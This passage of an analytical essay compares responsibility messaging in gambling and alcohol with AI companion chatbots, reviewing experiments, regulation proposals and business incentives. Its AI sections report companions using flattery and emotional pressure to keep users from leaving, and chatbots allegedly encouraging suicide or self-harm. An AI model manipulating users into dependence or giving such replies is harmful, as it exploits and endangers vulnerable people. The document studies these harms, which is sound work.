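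These findings may be compatible. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that participants in *Costly Distractions* repeated the kind of policy they had just read about because the researchers asked them to come up with policies of their own. The 2019 surveys also presented the nudge and the tax as options for the same decision, which would encourage people to treat them as substitutes. Raimi (2022) accepts that individual measures can crowd out climate policy but argues that this is avoidable, for instance by describing their effects accurately and presenting them as steps towards a larger goal. If that is right, the risk is greatest when somebody exaggerates a small measure and offers it in place of a large one, as a company does when it cites its slogan as a reason not to regulate.

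In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) reply to well-known behavioural scientists who were unconvinced by the original paper. Cass Sunstein, who helped to invent nudging and later worked in the White House, said he had never seen crowding out happen in government. Chater and Loewenstein reply that other senior officials have told them of cases, so both sides are relying on recollections. Michael Hallsworth objected that the line between the two kinds of policy is unclear. They reply that it depends on whose choices are at issue. A ban on cigarette displays, for example, nudges smokers but restricts what shopkeepers can do. They agree with critics that the two kinds of policy can work together, and say the danger comes from presenting one as an alternative to the other.

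### Does the framing weaken regulation?

None of these experiments used a gambling slogan, and most measured opinions within minutes. None tracked whether those opinions led to a law. This is the weakest step in the critics' argument, because two explanations predict the same pattern.

Responsibility slogans and weak gambling laws could appear together for either of two reasons. The slogans may persuade voters or ministers that gambling harm is a personal matter, which leads to less regulation. Or the industry's power may explain both, since an industry rich enough to pay for a national campaign can also pay for lobbying. In that case, the laws would be just as weak without the slogans.

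Chater and Loewenstein's later paper is closer to the second account than one might expect. They argue that social problems usually persist because powerful interests block reform, not because nobody knows what to do. They also say they do not regard crowding out as a main cause of slow progress on climate change or any other issue.

The history of gambling machines in Australia also favours the second account. In 2010 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended cutting the maximum bet to A$1 per button press, but governments did not do so. According to Hancock and Smith, the commission had already dropped a proposal to compensate people for harm, under pressure from the industry. Yet a 2014 analysis that they cite found that Australians favoured tougher restrictions, including compulsory limits set in advance. That would be surprising if years of "gamble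 responsibly" messages had worked mainly by turning the public against regulation. Some gamblers in the 2023 interviews also wanted restrictions on marketing and mandatory deposit limits, even though they blamed individuals for harm. Lobbying and governments' income from gambling taxes explain the lack of reform more easily than public opinion does.

The framing could still matter by giving ministers a respectable reason to do what lobbyists want. It would then be one of the ways industry exerts power. Companies threatened with regulation have repeatedly paid for such campaigns, which suggests that lobbyists would probably achieve at least a little less without the framing, but nobody has measured how much less.

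A long randomised trial could test one half of the question. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand adults to see, over some months, advertisements urging responsible gambling, advertisements about how gambling companies operate, or neither. They would then ask participants for their views on particular rules, such as a maximum stake, and repeat the questions a year later. A smaller trial with legislators' staff would be more useful, since they are closer to decisions about such rules.

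Testing the other half, from opinion to law, means comparing places over time. Researchers would record when campaigns began in each state or country, how much companies spent on lobbying, how much tax gambling brought in, and which proposed rules passed. If the framing has an effect of its own, proposals should fail more often once a campaign starts, even where lobbying and tax income have not changed. Campaigns started by health agencies would be especially informative, because industry power is less likely to explain both the message and the law. Australia's 2023 change of slogans is a poor natural experiment because the new slogans still address the individual gambler. Internal government papers could also help if they showed that a minister dropped a bill because a voluntary scheme existed.

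### The argument applied to AI

Writers on AI have begun to make similar criticisms. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling a US Senate hearing that the company wants to give adult users a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible". The article treats this as an example of a company passing on responsibility for harm, although a defender of informed choice could approve of Altman's statement.

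In *Big tech, the state, or you?*, Stahl, Ali and colleagues (2026) ask who is responsible if generative AI turns out to be addictive. They divide responsibility among governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, and give the companies the key role. Bernd Stahl, a professor at the University of Nottingham, explains why in a shorter article, *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026). The companies hold the data that could show which features encourage addiction, and they profit if people use the product more. He also gives users some responsibility, but says experience with other addictions has shown that appeals to moderation are not enough.

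This is closer to the Reno position than it sounds, but Stahl puts much less of the burden on the user. He also acknowledges that the science is unsettled, that AI addiction is not formally recognized and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use". His case for giving companies the key role would still hold if those researchers are right, since it depends on data and profit rather than on a diagnosis.

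The law professor Gaia Bernstein wants much stronger measures. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, describes three layers of harm from companion bots:

- **Missing guardrails.** Bots have encouraged suicide and self-harm, and engaged in sexual role-play with minors.
- **Addictive design.** Companies use flattery and human-like behaviour to create emotional dependence.
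- **Lost social skills.** Children may fail to learn how to handle disagreement and embarrassment with real people, and adults may lose the skill.

Bernstein argues that most of the laws lawmakers have proposed deal only with the first. She models her approach on the regulation of medicines. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for medical use. Bernstein would instead judge products by their effect on health. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion had working guardrails, did not foster excessive use and did not displace human relationships. She proposes recalls for companions already on sale. She argues that the so-called "ban" on companions for children is really a recall, because companies could return to the market with a safer product.

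Bernstein distrusts voluntary measures for a different reason than the gambling critics do. She argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to competitors that don't, so even a well-meaning company cannot afford to act alone. A rule that binds all companies removes that disadvantage. Her argument applies even if AI companies are not promoting self-control as a way to avoid regulation, but it depends on companies earning more when people use companions more, which is doubtful for subscribers who pay a flat fee.

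She is also sceptical of leaving the matter to parents, because children get round parental controls and companies have little reason to enforce them. The gambling critics make a similar complaint about self-exclusion, that the company offers a tool and somebody else takes the blame when it fails.

Her evidence on loneliness is weaker than her conclusion. She writes that companions "actively accelerate" a loneliness epidemic, and notes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 but only 35 in 2024. Companion apps were still rare in 2022, so they can't have caused most of that fall. They may be making loneliness worse now, but lonely people may also be more likely to choose a companion. A company seeking approval under her scheme would also struggle to separate cause from effect, because it would have to show that its product was not displacing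 friendships that might have faded anyway.

Bernstein's most urgent proposals concern children. The Reno argument is about adults, so it gives no reason to oppose removing companions from the market for 13-year-olds. Her main dispute with the defenders of informed choice is over adults, for whom she would also require proof of safety before a new companion could go on sale.

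## The case that AI companions are unlike gambling

Defenders of informed choice and their critics can both apply their arguments about betting to chatbots with few changes. Others think gambling is the wrong comparison. Different writers make different parts of this case, usually while arguing about something else, and some of them earn their living from chatbots. Together they point to four differences: who gains when the customer loses, how much the company earns from extra use, how the harm happens, and whether the product can respond to it.

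### Whether the company gains what the user loses

When the care worker loses £900 of his rent money, the betting site gains it, but a companion company earns nothing directly when a user becomes lonelier or sleeps badly. It collects its fee whether or not the user is harmed, and the service may leave the user better off.

Sotala (2023) makes this case in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, and discloses that he works for a company that develops coaching chatbots. He thinks a chatbot romance is probably worse than a good human relationship, but better than an abusive one and often better than none. He argues that some relief from loneliness could help very lonely people find a partner, because they may otherwise be too hopeless to look or so desperate that they put others off. This is his reply to the usual worry that contented users will stop looking. He also cites a married man whose chatbot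 inspired him to treat his wife more lovingly. The man believed the chatbot had kept his family together.

Sotala also suspects that what users call addiction is closer to infatuation. Somebody who has gone hungry for years will eat too much at first, then slow down, and users may do the same with AI companions. If he is right, heavy use should usually fall after a few months, which companies could check in their own records. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that AI may in some ways be better company than many real people. His part of academia reacted badly to this, according to Feedbagel's *The Promise and Perils of A.I. Companions in Addressing Loneliness*.

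Some addiction researchers also doubt the comparison. The two main diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder but not a disorder of chatbot use (Vasiliu, 2026, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*). Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, count at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on substance use disorders. They argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, and that existing research does not provide it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a later review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots also found no proof of a distinct addiction. However, most studies of heavy chatbot use survey people only once, so they could easily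 miss a problem that develops slowly.

Critics can reply that a product may comfort people at first and leave them worse off over time. Yutong Zhang, whose study found the lowest well-being among users who confided most in their chatbots, called companions a social snack "if not downright junk food", according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that the apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. If a companion keeps its users lonely, the company does profit from harming them, because they have more reason to keep paying. People can also have a problem without a diagnosis. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) studies users' own accounts of addiction, which involve escapist role-play and long chains of questions as well as companionship.

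Researchers could test the two views by randomly offering companions to some lonely people and not others, then comparing the groups a year later. If Sotala is right, the group offered companions would be less lonely and see at least as much of other people. The junk food comparison implies the opposite.

### What an extra hour earns

An extra bet earns a casino money, but an extra message from a subscriber on a flat fee only adds to the company's computing bill:

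monthly profit from a subscriber = fee − (cost per reply × number of replies)

In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its most expensive personal plan because "people use it much more than we expected" (Fortune, 2025). Friend, which makes an AI pendant, has even more reason to want customers to talk to its product less, since it charges them once and then pays for every conversation. Sacra's *Friend Absorbs AI Inference Costs* concludes that the business works only if use stays limited.

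Companies have used this point in their own defence. In *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023), Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that because the company made its money from subscriptions, it did not try to maximise engagement, and that it nudged users to go out and meet people. She called rivals' attempts to keep users in the app as long as possible "really dangerous". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) similarly claims that spending less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

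The weakness in this defence is that heavy use can affect who subscribes and how long they stay. Character.AI lets people chat for free and then turns its heaviest users into subscribers, according to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*. Renewal matters too. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and each reply costs it 0.2 cents. With a constant chance of cancelling, a customer stays for an average of one month divided by that chance, so a 20% chance means five months. These figures are invented:

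| Subscriber | Replies a day | Monthly profit | Chance of cancelling each month | Expected total profit |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Casual | 50 | $7 | 20% | $35 |
| Attached | 100 | $4 | 5% | $80 |
| Talks all day | 300 | −$8 | 5% | −$160 |

On these numbers, the most profitable customer is somebody who feels unable to leave but doesn't talk too much. This differs from a casino, which profits most from customers who keep betting, but it still gives the company a reason to encourage dependence. Replika also charges for intimate role-play. In *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, the journalist Tasnim Rödder suggested to Kuyda that this might tie users more closely to the app, and Kuyda answered, "If it helps you feel better – why not?"

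Advertising makes the business more like gambling, because it rewards extra hours of use. OpenAI expects advertising to become one of its largest income sources, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* notes that the plan works only if engagement remains high. Even in the 2025 statement, OpenAI said it paid attention to whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly. Both short, useful visits and dependence would bring users back often.

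An AI companion business resembles a casino if profit per user keeps rising with hours of use, up to the heaviest users. Profit here means the total over the whole time a user stays, after computing costs. If it peaks at moderate use, as in the invented example, the resemblance is weaker.

### Harm from a single reply

Someone who places a £1 bet can lose only £1, and gambling losses usually take many bets to become ruinous. But a chatbot can do serious harm in one conversation if it gives a dangerous reply to a person in crisis.

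The worst allegations concern what chatbots say to users. By October 2025, families of teenagers had filed six lawsuits over chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). In one, a Character.AI chatbot allegedly asked a 14-year-old boy whether "he had a plan" for suicide. Advice about moderation would do little to prevent this kind of harm, because even someone who rarely uses an app can receive a dangerous reply. The obvious remedy is to make the chatbot's replies safer.

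Chatbots also raise a legal question that roulette wheels do not, which is whether the First Amendment should protect what they produce. FIRE, an American free speech group, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that it should, because otherwise the government would have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people. But focusing on content does not shift responsibility back to users. In POLITICO's *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, the law professor Jane Bambauer notes that people harmed by a social media post can sue whoever wrote it, whereas for a chatbot "there's just no other party to sue".

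Critics of the companies do not have to choose between harmful content and excessive use, and the lawsuits allege both. So does Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is suing OpenAI. At a press conference covered in Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, he accused its products of being addictive and of encouraging children to do dangerous things. The two are also linked by simple probability. If each conversation has an independent chance *p* of producing a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one in *n* conversations is:

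1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 100,000, a person who has ten conversations runs a 0.01% risk, and a person who has ten a day for a year runs a risk of about 3.6%. Each heavy user would therefore face a much higher risk, even if dangerous replies had nothing to do with dependence. Light users could still account for most cases if there were enough of them. The real risk may also rise as a conversation goes on or as the user comes to trust the character, in which case the formula understates the gap between heavy and light users.

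Researchers could use chat logs to test which account is closer to the truth, by comparing how much people had used a chatbot before they came to harm with how much similar, unharmed users had used one. Lawsuits alone are not enough evidence, because a family may be more likely to sue when it finds months of messages than when it finds one bad exchange.

### A product that can detect distress

An online casino can look for signs of harm in a customer's bets, but an AI companion company has what its users write about their own lives, and its product can reply to them.

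OpenAI said in 2025 that it was developing tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress and direct people to help. It worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate difficult conversations. Kuyda told Rödder that AI models could now recognise dangerous situations earlier. She also said responsibility lies with the founders of companion apps, not with users, which is the opposite of responsibility framing. Yet she compared the technology to a knife, which one person uses to make a salad and another to kill. She replied "We can't guarantee that" when asked how she could rule out a suicide involving Replika.

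A system that can detect what a user feels can also use that information to keep the user talking. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that companions from five of six companies used emotional pressure when people tried to say goodbye. In *Love in the Time of Algorithms*, von Csefalvay compares companion apps to slot machines and argues that companies have an enormous incentive to reward users unpredictably. This part of the comparison is imprecise because, as Vasiliu observes, chatbots always reply immediately, while people on social media don't know who will reply. A chatbot's answers can still vary in how pleasing they are, but emotional pressure at the end of a conversation does not depend on chance.

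Detection also fails. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. When detection works, the company has less excuse, since *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* blames companies partly because they can monitor users.

The case therefore depends on what happens after a system detects a problem. Companies could publish how often they flag users as dependent, how the chatbot responds, and whether those users later cut down or get help. Outsiders could run test accounts that imitate such users. The ability to detect distress counts strongly in companions' favour if they respond by easing people towards other support, even when the company loses subscriptions, but it makes no practical difference to users if the companions carry on as before.

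### Other comparisons

Social media is an alternative to gambling as a comparison for AI companions. In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, law professor Bernstein argues that social media and companion companies both try to maximise time spent, but that companion companies' business models are still changing and easier to influence. Stahl, in an essay republished by Stuff, asks whether the reasoning behind Meta and YouTube's defeat in a social media addiction trial applies to generative AI. *Human 2.0?* points out that companion users, unlike social media users, are not interacting with other people.

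Stahl and colleagues warn AI companies of costs like those that hit the tobacco and pharmaceutical industries. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to illegal drugs and calls dependence on them "probably lifelong". The evidence supports neither claim. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers, which harmed his sleep and work. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters, and he improved over the next ten days. One case cannot show how most people fare, but a similar treatment would probably not work for heroin dependence.

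The comparison with medicines suits a product that helps some people and harms others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and sorted them into types, because the same product may affect people differently. Video games with loot boxes are the closest to gambling, since players pay for a chance at a rare item. But games mostly offer achievement and competition, while companions offer emotional connection.

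Each comparison leads to different expectations:

| Comparison | Who is harmed | Who pays |
|--|--|--|
| Gambling | Mainly people who lose more than they can afford, and their families | Gamblers, in proportion to their losses |
| Social media | Mainly heavy users, especially the young | Advertisers, who pay more when people spend longer |
| Tobacco | Most long-term users, with more harm from heavier use | Users, in proportion to how much they consume |
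| Medicines | Susceptible people, sometimes at ordinary doses | Patients or insurers, whether or not the treatment helps |
| Games with random rewards | Mainly players who overspend | Players who buy the most chances |

One row may not fit every companion. An app funded by advertising has the same incentives as social media, while an app that charges a flat fee may be closer to a medicine. A single app could also have some users who see ads and others who pay a flat fee.

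### Where the three views part

The defenders of informed choice, the critics who say that companies shift blame, and those who reject the gambling comparison disagree about four matters of fact:

| Question | Informed choice | Blame-shifting | Unlike gambling |
|--|--|--|--|
| Do messages about responsible use work? | They can, if accurate and combined with tools | Hardly, and they distract from the product | They miss harm that comes from a single reply |
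| Does revenue depend on heavy users? | Perhaps, but many can afford it and enjoy it | Yes, including many who are harmed | Not necessarily, since heavy use costs money |
| Does design target heavy users? | It should not exploit them | Yes, because restraint would cost the company | It can also detect distress and help |
| Does heavy use harm people? | A small minority | Enough people to justify changing the product | Nobody has shown this, and some may benefit |

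The last question affects how much the others matter. If heavy use rarely harms anyone, a company that earns most of its money from heavy users may have many satisfied customers, and a message telling them to stop would not help them. If heavy use often harms people, the same revenue gives the company a reason to resist any effective measure. Dangerous replies to light users would need fixing in either case.

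## Whether messages to gamble or drink responsibly change behaviour

A responsible-use message has to get past three hurdles before it can reduce harm. People must notice it, they must intend to act on it, and they must then spend or drink less. Some people drop out at each stage, and the losses multiply. Suppose that half of a betting site's customers notice a message, that one in ten of those decides to cut down, and that half of those actually do:

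50% × 10% × 50% = 2.5% of customers

On these made-up figures, a campaign could be well known and still change behaviour little. But 2.5% of several million customers is a lot of people, so even a small effect could be worth having if the campaign costs little to run.

In its foreword to Revealing Reality's *In control* (2019), the Senet Group wrote that the "When the Fun Stops, Stop" campaign had reached some 82% of regular gamblers. That is impressive for an advertising campaign, but the figure measures only reach and doesn't show that anybody stopped gambling.

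### What the messages ask people to do

Advice to drink responsibly is hard to follow if people don't know what counts as responsible. Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014) examined advertisements for beer, spirits and alcopops in American magazines from 2008 to 2010. Of these advertisements, 87% contained a responsibility message, but none of the messages defined responsible drinking or mentioned situations where people should not drink at all. The researchers also judged that 88% of the messages helped to promote the product.

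Vague wording can still be good for a company's image. Smith, Atkin and Roznowski (2006) showed brewers' "responsible drinking" commercials to teenagers and young adults. The viewers disagreed about what the commercials meant but mostly thought well of both the commercials and the brewers.

Vague gambling slogans like Australia's "gamble responsibly" have also been used elsewhere. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* cites "keep the fun in the game" from Ontario and "so that gambling remains a game" from Switzerland. Both present gambling as enjoyable, and neither mentions a limit. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) describe an audit that found British companies mostly used short slogans, some of which promoted gambling or put all the responsibility on the individual.

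Companies can also make precise information hard to use. British gambling companies have to publish warnings about the odds of their games. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022), in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, found that the companies overwhelmingly put these in small type, in a confusing format or on obscure help screens. "Sludge" is design that makes a helpful choice harder, the opposite of a nudge. People who defend gambling as an informed choice should object to this as much as the critics do.

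Safer gambling messages also compete with far more advertising for gambling. Researchers at the University of Bristol estimated that the British industry spends more than £1.5 billion a year on advertising. The charity GambleAware's "Bet Regret" campaign cost £3.3 million in 2019, about 0.22% of that.

### Slogans and actual bets

Gamblers seem to ignore most generic slogans. Lole and colleagues (2019) tracked the eye movements of sports bettors looking at betting advertisements and found that the bettors routinely overlooked "gamble responsibly". A slogan that people don't look at is unlikely to change how they bet. British researchers have tested directly, with real money, whether such slogans affect betting.

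*Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised online experiments with British gamblers. In the first, 506 people accepted or rejected a series of bets on real football matches. Those who saw the slogan accepted 41.3% of the bets, compared with 37.8% for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but an effective warning would be expected to reduce betting.

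The industry objected that the message in this experiment lacked the usual GambleAware and over-18 logos, that the 10p stakes were too small, and that people were not betting their own money (Newall, 2020). For the next two experiments, the researchers copied an updated message from the industry's website. They also paid each participant £3 for an earlier task, and participants could keep or bet that money.

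These changes made little difference. In a roulette game with about 1,500 players, players who saw the yellow version of the slogan staked 3.6% more of their available money than players who saw no message (uncertainty range 0 to 7.3%). A black-and-white version had no credible effect. The slogan also had no credible effect on football bets in the third experiment, which had about 1,000 participants.

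The experiments found no sign that the slogan protects people, and only weak evidence that it encourages them to gamble. They measured betting within minutes of people seeing the message. Someone playing a few spins with £3 may never reach the point where the fun stops, so the slogan could still affect longer or more painful sessions.

Most of the British gambling industry replaced the slogan with "Take time to think" in October 2021. In *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues gave gamblers £5 for typing out distorted letters and let them stake it on roulette. One group didn't see the new slogan, a second saw it throughout, and a third saw it throughout and also had to close a pop-up showing it before playing. Among the 2,278 people in the final sample, neither version had a credible effect on the share of money staked, the number of spins,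 the speed of play or clicks for help. The researchers calculated that 500 people per group would give them a 79% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in the share staked. They recruited more people than that, but they could easily have missed an effect of one or two points.

The same small group of researchers ran these four experiments, using the same online panel. Newall has also worked on projects funded by public bodies and by Clean Up Gambling, a campaign group. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but a test by another team on a real betting site would be more convincing.

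Television advertisements may do worse than slogans. For *Not always as advertised*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues asked 2,741 British gamblers about their urge to gamble before and after a 30-second advertisement. The researchers compared the changes with those among people who saw an advertisement for something unrelated, such as instant coffee:

| Advertisement | Urge to gamble, compared with the unrelated advertisement |
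|--|--|
| A gambling company's special offer | Higher |
| A gambling company's safer gambling advertisement | Higher |
| GambleAware's "Bet Regret" campaign | About the same |
| GambleAware's campaign against stigma | Lower |

The companies' safer gambling advertisements used the same branding and colours as their ordinary ones, which may explain why they made people want to gamble. That urge may not have led them to bet, and nobody measured how long the change lasted. The British government's 2023 plan for gambling reform cited such advertisements among its reasons for not adopting restrictions on gambling advertising like those in Spain and Belgium. This supports the critics' argument about regulation more directly than the experiments on opinion do, although it cannot show what the government would have done without the advertisements.

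### Messages that interrupt play

Pop-up messages have a better record. They appear on the screen during play, and many stay there until the gambler closes them, so they are hard to miss. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined the results of 18 papers. The papers measured different things, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

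*g* = difference between the groups' averages ÷ standard deviation

Pop-ups had an average effect (*g*) of about 0.5 on behaviour, such as the number of bets, the amount spent or whether people kept to a limit. The average effect was about 0.4 for mental outcomes, such as remembering the message or holding fewer mistaken beliefs about the odds. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average person who saw a pop-up did better than about 69% of the comparison group. This is a moderate effect, stronger than any in the experiments on slogans.

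The result probably overstates what pop-ups would achieve on a betting site over a year. Fourteen of the 18 papers covered only laboratory studies, and seven used university students. Only two followed people up, after one week and two weeks. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average may combine some pop-ups that work well with others that hardly work. However, the usual statistical check for missing unpublished studies did not lower the estimate.

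A pop-up can also change how people gamble without reducing their losses. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which a pop-up made people who were losing bet more slowly but did not reduce their average stake, which continued to rise. Someone who places 10% fewer bets but stakes 10% more on each can expect to lose almost as much as before (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99).

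In a more recent review, *Evaluating the effectiveness of responsible gambling messages*, Gaudett, Pellizzari and colleagues (2025) looked at all kinds of responsible gambling messages. Of 3,200 articles, only 18 met their criteria, and these contained 20 studies. They concluded that messages work better when they interrupt play and get gamblers to assess their own behaviour, for example by asking whether they are in control. They also recommended different messages for people at different levels of risk. However, they said the evidence that these messages improve beliefs and behaviour is limited.

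### What people intend and what they do

Bokobza and colleagues measured all three outcomes in one trial, which helps show where a message loses its effect. They work for the Behavioural Insights Team, the research company that began as the British government's Nudge Unit. In August 2025 they showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling site and asked them either to choose a game and stake up to £100 of imaginary money or to close the site.

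Some participants saw no message. Others saw an informative message adapted from a real company's site, or a "normalising" message that used a rollercoaster to present safety tools as something for everybody. A final group saw the normalising message with an added prompt to reflect on their own gambling. The researchers then asked everyone how likely they were to take six protective steps in the next three months, such as setting a deposit limit or contacting a helpline. The table gives the average share who said they were likely to take a step. The last column is calculated from the number of people in each group who chose a game:

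| Message | Remembered a safer gambling message | Likely to act: people not at risk | Likely to act: people at risk | Closed the site without choosing a game |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | Not applicable | 13.4% | 32.7% | 8% |
| Informative | 41.5% | 15.9% | 35.1% | 17% |
| Normalising | 49.4% | 20.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Normalising, with reflection | 54.5% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 14% |

Only about half of the participants remembered seeing a message, though the mock site had none of the promotions that would compete with it on a real gambling site. Across the whole sample, the normalising messages raised the share likely to act from 21.1% to 24.5%. The informative message's effect was close to significant (p = 0.06), and the trial could not show that the normalising messages worked better.

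The increase came mainly from people with no sign of gambling problems. None of the messages significantly changed intentions among people at risk, defined broadly as anyone who scored at least 1 on a short version of the PGSI. This group already had stronger intentions to act, which left less room for improvement, and it was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even so, a message that mostly persuades people with no gambling problems to set a limit would do little for the people who lose most.

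The behavioural results are mixed. Roughly twice as many people closed the site without choosing a game when they saw a message, and the difference was statistically significant for all three messages. Among those who chose a game, no message significantly changed how much they staked. The money was imaginary and the participants had come to fill in a survey, so they gave up nothing by declining to play. Bokobza and colleagues treat the effect on intentions as an upper limit on the effect in real life.

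*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024), a review of 55 studies, describes an Australian trial in which Heirene and Gainsbury sent messages about deposit limits to some of the roughly 25,000 betting-site customers in the study. Of those who received a message, 0.71% set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who did not. The rate was almost nine times as high, but the difference amounts to about one extra person setting a limit for every 160 who received a message.

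Setting a limit doesn't necessarily lead people to gamble less, either. Customers who set limits in the Australian trial did reduce their gambling, but they may already have decided to cut down. In another trial in the same review, Ivanova and colleagues prompted new online customers to set a limit. More of them set one, but the group as a whole did not gamble less. A company that measured only how many people used the tool could count such a prompt as a success.

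### Australia's new taglines

Australia's seven new messages are more specific than "gamble responsibly". Some, such as "Chances are you're about to lose", stress the odds. "What are you prepared to lose today? Set a deposit limit" includes a specific action, and "Imagine what you could be buying instead" draws attention to better uses for the money.

The government chose the seven lines mainly by how people reacted to them. Spicer, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *‘Gambling products are designed to be addictive’*, explain that participants in the tests rated the messages and described what they might do, but did not gamble. Mills, Grimes and colleagues (2023), in *‘Odds Are: They Win’*, report that "Chances are you're about to lose" did best in those tests.

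The trial that Rockloff, Newall and colleagues (2022) report in *Behavioural trial for consistent gambling messaging under the National Consumer Protection Framework*, which Australian governments commissioned while they were looking for better messages, shows why favourable ratings may not be enough. The researchers recruited 2,074 people who bet on sports or races at least monthly, and randomly assigned them to three kinds of message:

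- **Social norms**, such as "wise bettors stick to a budget".
- **Positive emotions**, such as "your family will appreciate you keeping your gambling spend to a reasonable level".
- **Standard advice**, such as "gamble responsibly" and "only bet what you can afford".

Participants saw nine messages over three weeks, and the researchers followed them for five weeks. Participants rated the positive messages as the most helpful on average, although the most popular message was "only bet what you can afford". But the three groups did not differ significantly in how much money they bet or how long they gambled.

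All three groups improved during the trial, but every group received messages, so the improvement may have had another cause. People who know that researchers are watching their gambling may cut down or report less of it, and answering questions about it every week may make them think about it more. The trial therefore suggests that these kinds of message don't differ greatly in their effects, but it doesn't show that they all fail.

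British researchers have since asked more than 4,000 British gamblers to rate ten messages of the Australian type (*Positive emotional harm prevention (safer) gambling messages*, 2026). The existing Australian messages scored well, though some new ones may do better, and this type seemed to suit people already suffering substantial harm. Like the tests behind the original seven, this study measured ratings. To find out whether the taglines reduce losses, researchers would need betting records from before and after the change, ideally compared with records from a similar market that kept its old slogan.

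### Responsible drinking messages, prices and opening hours

Messages about responsible drinking may even lead people to drink more. Mills and colleagues cite a set of experiments by Moss, Albery and colleagues (2015), who recruited 225 students without drinking problems and served many of them in a laboratory fitted out as a bar. The students thought they were comparing the taste of drinks, while the researchers measured how much they drank. They drank more when posters promoting responsible drinking were on the walls. In the last experiment, they drank more even though they paid little visual attention to the posters.

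Posters about drinking may simply remind people of alcohol. The experiments were small and measured a single session, and students without drinking problems may react differently from heavy drinkers. But the results are a good reason to test a campaign before paying for it.

Mialon and McCambridge (2018) reviewed research on alcohol companies' own social responsibility initiatives, which include education campaigns, and found no robust evidence that these reduce harmful drinking either. According to the review of harm-minimisation tools, some researchers argue that companies design responsible drinking campaigns as marketing. The review also reports a concern that such campaigns reinforce people's existing drinking habits.

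The evidence that prices affect drinking is much stronger. Economists measure this with price elasticity:

price elasticity = percentage change in consumption ÷ percentage change in price

Wagenaar, Salois and Komro (2009) combined 112 studies and found average price elasticities of −0.46 for beer, −0.69 for wine and −0.80 for spirits. A 10% rise in the price of beer would therefore reduce beer drinking by about 4.6%. Heavy drinking also fell when prices rose, but by less, with an elasticity of −0.28.

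In May 2018 Scotland set a minimum price of 50p per unit of alcohol, which mainly raised the price of the cheapest drinks. Wyper and colleagues (2023) compared Scotland with England and estimated that the policy reduced deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4% up to the end of 2020. The researchers measured deaths rather than intentions, although this was not a randomised trial and Scotland and England may have differed in other ways.

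Limits on availability can work too. In 2008 the authorities in New South Wales required pubs in central Newcastle to close before 5 a.m. Kypri and colleagues (2011) found that night-time assaults fell by about 37% compared with a nearby area where closing times stayed the same.

Defenders of informed choice can still object that these measures are unfair to moderate drinkers, but that objection is no reason to expect a slogan to reduce harm as much.

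### Messages about the industry

If telling people to control themselves does little, campaigners could instead use counter-industry messages, which are health messages about a company's products and practices. Greater Manchester's local authorities launched one of Britain's first such gambling campaigns, "Odds Are: They Win", in October 2022. They developed it with people who had experienced gambling harm. These participants rejected an early set of designs because they looked too much like gambling advertisements, and had a roulette wheel replaced with a scratch card in case the wheel tempted anybody to gamble.

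The posters, on trams and in coffee shops, described the main purpose of gambling companies as making profit from customers' losses. Mills and colleagues report that the campaign reached an estimated 1.4 million people in a three-month pilot. Like the Senet Group's 82%, this figure doesn't show whether people gambled less. Mills and colleagues call for a proper evaluation.

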